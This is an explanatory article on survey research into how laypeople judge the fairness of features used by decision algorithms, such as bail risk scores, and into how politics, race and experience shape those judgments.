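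The researchers surveyed 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers, including those in their pilots, between November 2019 and June 2020. The main surveys covered 56 features across six domains: bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. Each worker judged eight to ten features in one domain. The first main survey, with 485 workers, used the original eight properties. When neutral verdicts were left out, the property ratings predicted 82 per cent of verdicts across all domains, from 78 per cent for unemployment aid to 88 per cent for loans. A model trained on one domain and tested on the other five was right 79 to 82 per cent of the time on average, so the pattern of reasoning was not peculiar to bail.

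In most domains, though, relevance alone predicted people's fairness judgments better than the other seven properties combined, and often as well as all eight. The same was true of the 2018 data. So the domains may share little more than the rule that relevant information is fair to use.

To see what people meant by "relevant", Albach and Wright ran two more surveys. In one, 585 workers rated whether a feature would make decisions more accurate, instead of whether it was relevant. Predictions of fairness judgments got worse in every domain except hospital care, which suggests that some people had used "relevant" to mean "fair". But in most domains the accuracy rating alone still predicted better than the other seven properties together. In the second survey, 592 workers rated only those seven. Predictions hardly improved, but reliability gained weight in five domains and causing the outcome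 gained weight in all six, so these two properties seem to overlap with relevance.

Albach and Wright conclude that people care most about whether a feature makes decisions more accurate, but the result varied with which respondents were included. When they left out white respondents, whether a feature causes the outcome predicted verdicts on hospital care better than whether it improves accuracy. When they left out men, accuracy lost its advantage in predicting verdicts on insurance.

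Albach suggests that a classifier's accuracy could itself serve as a measure of process fairness. If so, removing unpopular features might make a process seem less fair by making its predictions worse. The surveys do not show this, because respondents rated individual features rather than whole classifiers. Respondents also rated whether they thought a feature would increase accuracy, but people who object to a feature may be reluctant to admit that it would. Even in the 2016 MPI-SWS survey, which asked people to assume that a feature increased accuracy, most did not call it fair to use race.

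### Reasons in people's own words

The first MPI-SWS pilot cannot show that the list of eight properties is complete. Respondents chose from reasons the researchers had written, or could write their own in a box. Fewer than 3 per cent used the box, perhaps because ticking a ready-made reason is easier than writing a new one.

Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,095 American adults to rate how fair it was for a car insurer and a lender to use 16 types of personal data each, including race and sex. Respondents could also explain their ratings. They read that, according to the companies' statistical analysis, every type helped to predict insurance claims or unpaid loans. They still drew sharp moral distinctions between the types, so a company's assurance that data are predictive is not enough to make their use seem fair.

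Many explanations concerned whether the data had a logical connection to what the company wanted to predict, which is close to the properties of relevance and causing the outcome. In others, people objected to categories that lump together people who differ morally. A low credit score, for example, can belong to someone who spent recklessly or to someone who lost a job. None of the eight properties quite captures this complaint, though volitionality comes near it. Kiviat also found that people sometimes rated data about seemingly free choices no more favourably than race or sex.

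A Dutch survey of 999 people found similar reasoning outside the United States (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025, *Discrimination and AI in insurance*). Respondents thought it unfair to base a premium on a characteristic that seemed illogical to them, and fairer to use something they could influence. Some Dutch car insurers had charged more when a customer's house number included a letter, such as 10A. The letter has no obvious connection to driving, and customers have little influence over it.

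The Dutch respondents also thought it unfair for a practice to make poor people pay more. The MPI-SWS list has no clear place for this objection because its question about disparity covers only legally protected groups, such as those defined by race, gender, age, religion, national origin or disability.

### How far concerns go beyond discrimination

The 2018 study shows that people object to the use of information that anti-discrimination law does not restrict. It is much weaker evidence that discrimination matters little to their judgments, because the COMPAS questionnaire leaves out race and gender, the features most likely to raise concerns about discrimination. In the group's other surveys, these features ranked at or near the bottom for fairness.

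The two properties about discrimination also drew the most disagreement. Some of it may come from the questions, which asked respondents to guess whether using a topic "can have negative effects" on protected groups. If people understand a question differently, their answers won't predict well whether they judge the information fair to use, even when they care strongly about discrimination.

Albach and Wright partly filled the gap by including gender in four of their domains and race in one. In their surveys too, whether a feature caused disparity mattered little to people's judgments compared with whether it was relevant. Disparity mattered more in a few domains when the question about relevance was removed, so some people may have expressed worries about discrimination by calling a feature irrelevant.

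### Measuring perceived fairness

The 2018 study measured each property, and fairness itself, with a single question. The researchers had tested the wording in interviews with five people, who thought aloud as they answered. But with only one question for each idea, it is hard to tell whether people really disagreed or just understood the words differently. The phrase "vicious cycle" is especially open to interpretation. Psychologists usually ask several questions about the same idea and check that the answers agree.

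Some later researchers divide fairness into parts. In *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kleanthous and Kasinidou asked 150 people with legal connections to rate statements about six fairness constructs in three scenarios and to define algorithmic fairness themselves. Other researchers study groups that are surveyed less often. In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) wrote a questionnaire for Bangladeshi students about services such as ride-sharing and beauty filters.

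Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, argue that researchers should also study people's mental models of a system, including which features people think it uses and how they think it turns them into decisions. These mental models may be incomplete or wrong. The team hypothesizes that people judge their mental model instead of the system itself. Someone with the time and motivation to study the available information may build a detailed model, while someone else relies on superficial cues and simple rules. The project is at an early stage, and the team has not yet tested the hypothesis.

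If it is right, some disagreements in the MPI-SWS surveys may arise because respondents imagined different programs. Nobody told them how much friends' arrests counted, for example, so one person answering the question might picture a small adjustment to the score, and another a defendant who stays in jail because of his friends. Lindermayr and colleagues plan first to work out how to record people's mental models of one particular system. They also plan to interview people such as caseworkers, applicants and developers about which inputs they consider legitimate.

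## Who disagrees, and about what?

People's views of these features differ more clearly by politics than by race, gender, age or education. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues first noticed this in the survey for *Beyond Distributive Fairness*. Very liberal workers rated the features as less fair than very conservative workers did, and their support fell much more when they were asked to suppose that a feature increased disparity. Men and women gave similar answers, as did workers of different races. But the researchers compared only the two ends of the political scale and reported no statistical test, so a separate study was needed to test the pattern.

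### The 2022 survey

For *Dimensions of Diversity*, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited 363 Americans through the online research platform Prolific. They excluded people who failed an attention check, skipped personal questions or described their politics as "other", which left 329. Conservatives are scarce on such platforms, so the team recruited extra conservatives. They also recruited extra people who had served on a jury, been the victim of a crime or been to prison. The final sample still leaned liberal (51 per cent, against 25 per cent conservative), and 74 per cent were white.

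Respondents read about a bail algorithm modelled on COMPAS. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that using each of eight features from the ProPublica dataset was fair. They then answered questions about themselves and their experience of the law.

The researchers expected conservatives to give higher ratings, because conservatives tend to attribute crime to individual choices and liberals to social conditions. They expected women to give lower ratings than men, because earlier research had found women more concerned about fairness. They also had two rival predictions about self-interest. Women, people of colour and young people might object more than others to the use of gender, race and age respectively, because these features tend to raise their risk scores, or they might object less, because people sometimes defend arrangements that disadvantage them.

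The main analysis was a regression on all 2,632 ratings:

rating = constant + 0.236 × politics + effects of nine other characteristics + respondent's own tendency + error

The politics scale runs from 0 ("very liberal") to 4 ("very conservative"). A term for each respondent allows for people who give high or low ratings throughout. Each step toward "very conservative" adds 0.236 points to the average rating (standard error 0.045), so the two ends of the scale differ by a little under one point. None of the other nine characteristics had a statistically significant effect on the average.

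A second model estimated the effects for each feature separately. The baseline in the table is the predicted rating of a very liberal respondent under 25 who is neither male nor white and has no degree and no relevant experience. An asterisk marks an effect that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Feature | Baseline | Each step to the right | Attended a bail hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
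| Number of prior offences | 5.37 | +0.21* | −0.32 |
| Description of the charge | 5.67 | +0.21* | +0.03 |
| Degree of the charge | 5.67 | +0.21* | −0.11 |
| Juvenile felonies | 4.15 | +0.35* | −0.82* |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 3.39 | +0.41* | −0.70* |
| Age | 2.60 | +0.22* | +0.05 |
| Gender | 1.43 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Race | 1.08 | +0.19* | −0.13 |

Ratings differ much more between features than between liberals and conservatives. Changing the baseline respondent's politics to "very conservative" raises the rating for race only to about 1.8, which is still close to "strongly disagree". The political groups also ranked the features in almost the same order. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of features in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Eight features make 28 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in one of two identical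 rankings lowers tau from 1 to 0.93. Tau was close or equal to 1 for every two political groups.

Liberals and conservatives would therefore mostly agree on which feature a developer should drop first, but not on how many to drop. Juvenile misdemeanours are the clearest example. The model predicts that the baseline respondent would rate this feature below the neutral point of 4, and that an otherwise identical but very conservative respondent would rate it 5.0.

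### Bail hearings and chance findings

The roughly 48 people who had attended a bail hearing gave lower ratings to juvenile records. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues offer several possible reasons. A hearing can be distressing, and other research has linked hardship to greater support for redistribution. People who attended may have identified with the defendant. They may also have learned that many courts keep juvenile records confidential.

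It is hard to choose between these explanations because the survey did not ask whether people had attended as defendants, victims, lawyers or something else. Both crime victims and former prisoners were recruited, so the group was probably mixed. The data are also correlational, so people's views might come from whatever brought them to a hearing rather than from the hearing itself.

Some of these results could also be due to chance. The second model has 80 coefficients, ten for each feature, and about four would pass the 5 per cent test even if none of the characteristics mattered. Politics passes for seven of the eight features, which is far too often to be luck. Of the 72 coefficients for the other nine characteristics, three pass, and chance alone would produce three or four. Two of the three are for bail hearings, and the other suggests that men rated the use of race about a quarter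 of a point fairer than others did. The strongest of these results, for juvenile felonies, would not survive a standard correction for 72 tests. The researchers also had no prior hypothesis about the effect of bail hearings, so it needs to be tested again with more people.

Finding no effect is also weak evidence when few people have the characteristic. Only about 22 respondents had heard of COMPAS and about 25 had worked or trained in law, so the study could detect only large differences for these groups. Respondents were evenly split between women and men, and women did not object more than men to the use of gender. In a 2017 study by Emma Pierson, however, women were less willing than men to let an algorithm use gender when recommending university courses.

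White and non-white respondents also gave similar ratings for the use of race. But only about 19 respondents were black, too few to show whether black Americans see the matter differently. Albach and Wright also found few differences in their larger surveys, where only 21 of the 4,536 links they tested to race, gender or education were significant.

### Different facts or different values?

The 2018 study of reasons concluded that people weigh the properties of a feature in much the same way but disagree about the facts. That could also explain a political divide. If conservatives believe that a teenager chose to steal, and liberals believe that his circumstances pushed him into it, they will rate the volitionality of a juvenile record differently and so disagree about whether using it is fair, even though they reason in the same way. But they might equally agree about how much choice he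 had and disagree about how much it should count. The 2022 survey measured only judgments of fairness, not the latent properties, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Political views made the most difference for juvenile records, where people have the most room to argue about responsibility. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that political views matter less for the current charge and the adult record because these seem to show directly what a defendant deserves. In research on welfare, information about whether a claimant deserves help likewise outweighs people's political values.

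Beliefs about control cannot fully explain the political gap, because conservatives also gave higher ratings to the use of race, which nobody thinks a defendant chooses. Ratings rose by about 0.2 points per step on almost every feature, which looks more like a general difference in attitude, perhaps towards the courts or towards any use of an algorithm for bail. If so, part of the gap is unrelated to the features.

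### Algorithms that favour marginalised groups

In the later *Laypeople's Attitudes*, Lima and colleagues found sharper divisions when they asked about whom an algorithm favours rather than which features it uses. They ran two experiments, one with 598 participants on an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interview, and one with 595 on an algorithm that recommends defendants for release on bail.

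Each participant read about one of four algorithms. The affirmative algorithm was more likely to recommend people from historically marginalised groups than similar people from other groups. The discriminatory one did the same for historically privileged groups. The third treated similar people equally, and the description of the fourth did not mention groups. Participants rated the algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6. They also rated its objectivity, their trust in it and their support for it.

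Participants rated equal treatment fairest, on average 1.2 points above the affirmative algorithm in hiring and 2.0 points above it in bail. They rated the affirmative algorithm 0.9 points above the discriminatory one in hiring, but the two did not differ significantly in bail. The type of algorithm explained 19 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings in hiring and 24 per cent in bail, as measured by partial eta squared.

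Politics changed these judgments in the hiring experiment and race changed them in the bail experiment, though each of these interactions explained only about 2 per cent. The published averages and regression estimates imply roughly these gaps in perceived fairness:

| Participants | Equal treatment minus affirmative | Affirmative minus discriminatory |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, very liberal | 1.2 | 1.5 |
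| Hiring, very conservative | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Bail, non-white | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Bail, white | 2.3 | −0.2 |

In the hiring experiment, very liberal participants saw a large difference between favouring the marginalised and favouring the privileged, while very conservative participants saw little. The bail experiment showed the same split between non-white and white participants. The abstract reports that liberals and racial minorities rated affirmative algorithms as positively as equal treatment, but both groups rated equal treatment more than a point higher on fairness.

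Liberals leaned the same way in the bail experiment as in the hiring one, though the effect was not statistically significant, so the results don't establish that politics matters only in hiring and race only in bail.

Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement to beliefs about who is marginalised. They asked participants to name marginalised groups in their own words, and 82 per cent named racial minorities. In the hiring experiment, the odds of naming racial minorities rose by a factor of about 1.6 with each step towards "liberal" on a five-point scale. In the bail experiment, white participants were less likely than others to name them. These differences match the divisions over affirmative algorithms, but the team did not test whether participants who named more groups also rated those algorithms higher. Participants named the groups after reading about the algorithm, which may have influenced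 their answers.

If the disagreement is about facts, information should reduce it. The paragraphs on historical discrimination did not change people's ratings of the algorithms, but in the bail experiment they lowered the perceived fairness of real bail decisions by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

Information can also shift groups' judgements in opposite directions without changing the average. In the companion experiment *Lay Perceptions*, Lima and colleagues told some participants that employers had long rejected black applicants in favour of white ones. Everyone then read about a hiring algorithm that gave black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified white ones. The information had no overall effect, but white participants who received it rated the algorithm's outcomes about 0.3 points less fair, on a scale from −3 to 3, while non-white participants who received it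 rated them about 0.4 points fairer. Both groups still considered the algorithm unfair. The researchers suggest that a reminder of human prejudice can make a machine look objective by comparison. Differences in belief about racial injustice also statistically accounted for part of the racial difference in ratings, which more directly supports the idea that factual beliefs play a role.

None of this contradicts the 2022 finding that white and non-white respondents rated features alike. A question about whether it is fair to use race does not specify who will benefit, a factor that affected people's answers in the blinding experiment by Nyarko and colleagues. Someone can therefore reject race as an input in one survey and approve of an algorithm that favours black defendants in another.

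### Whose judgment should count?

Process fairness is measured as a share of the people asked, so the score depends on who is asked. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues wrote in 2018 that anyone from crowd workers to specialists could supply the judgments. In the 2022 paper, they apply their results to the expert groups and oversight boards that governments and companies have set up for algorithms. Discussions of diversity on these boards often focus on demographics. The team argues that boards also need members with different political views and members with direct experience of the decision in question, such as people who have attended a bail hearing.

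The evidence for political diversity is stronger than the evidence for experience, but political diversity matters more in small groups than in large ones. Reweighting the 2022 sample to match the country's political balance would raise the average rating by less than a tenth of a point. On a board of seven people, however, a few members can decide whether an algorithm may use juvenile records.

Professional background may also matter. In Kleanthous and Kasinidou's survey, people with legal connections often defined fairness as the absence of discrimination and stressed the quality of a system's output. A board of lawyers might therefore give less attention than the public to inputs that are legal but objectionable, such as a father's prison record.

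A more basic objection is that a majority's view of fairness can itself be unjust. Suppose all 48 respondents who had attended a bail hearing rejected the use of juvenile felonies and the other 281 accepted it. The feature would still have a process fairness of 0.85. The MPI-SWS measure gives dissenters some protection, because each objection to any feature lowers the score. But a small group can lower it only a little, and the developer sets the minimum acceptable score.

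One response is to give more weight to the people the decisions affect. They may know things that others do not, but they also have interests of their own. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which crowd workers considered an algorithm less fair if it had rated them badly, even when its decision was correct. People from disadvantaged groups also do not always judge a harmful system more severely, as the non-white participants in *Lay Perceptions* showed. Some limits on what an algorithm may use, such as those in anti-discrimination law, must therefore apply regardless of the vote.
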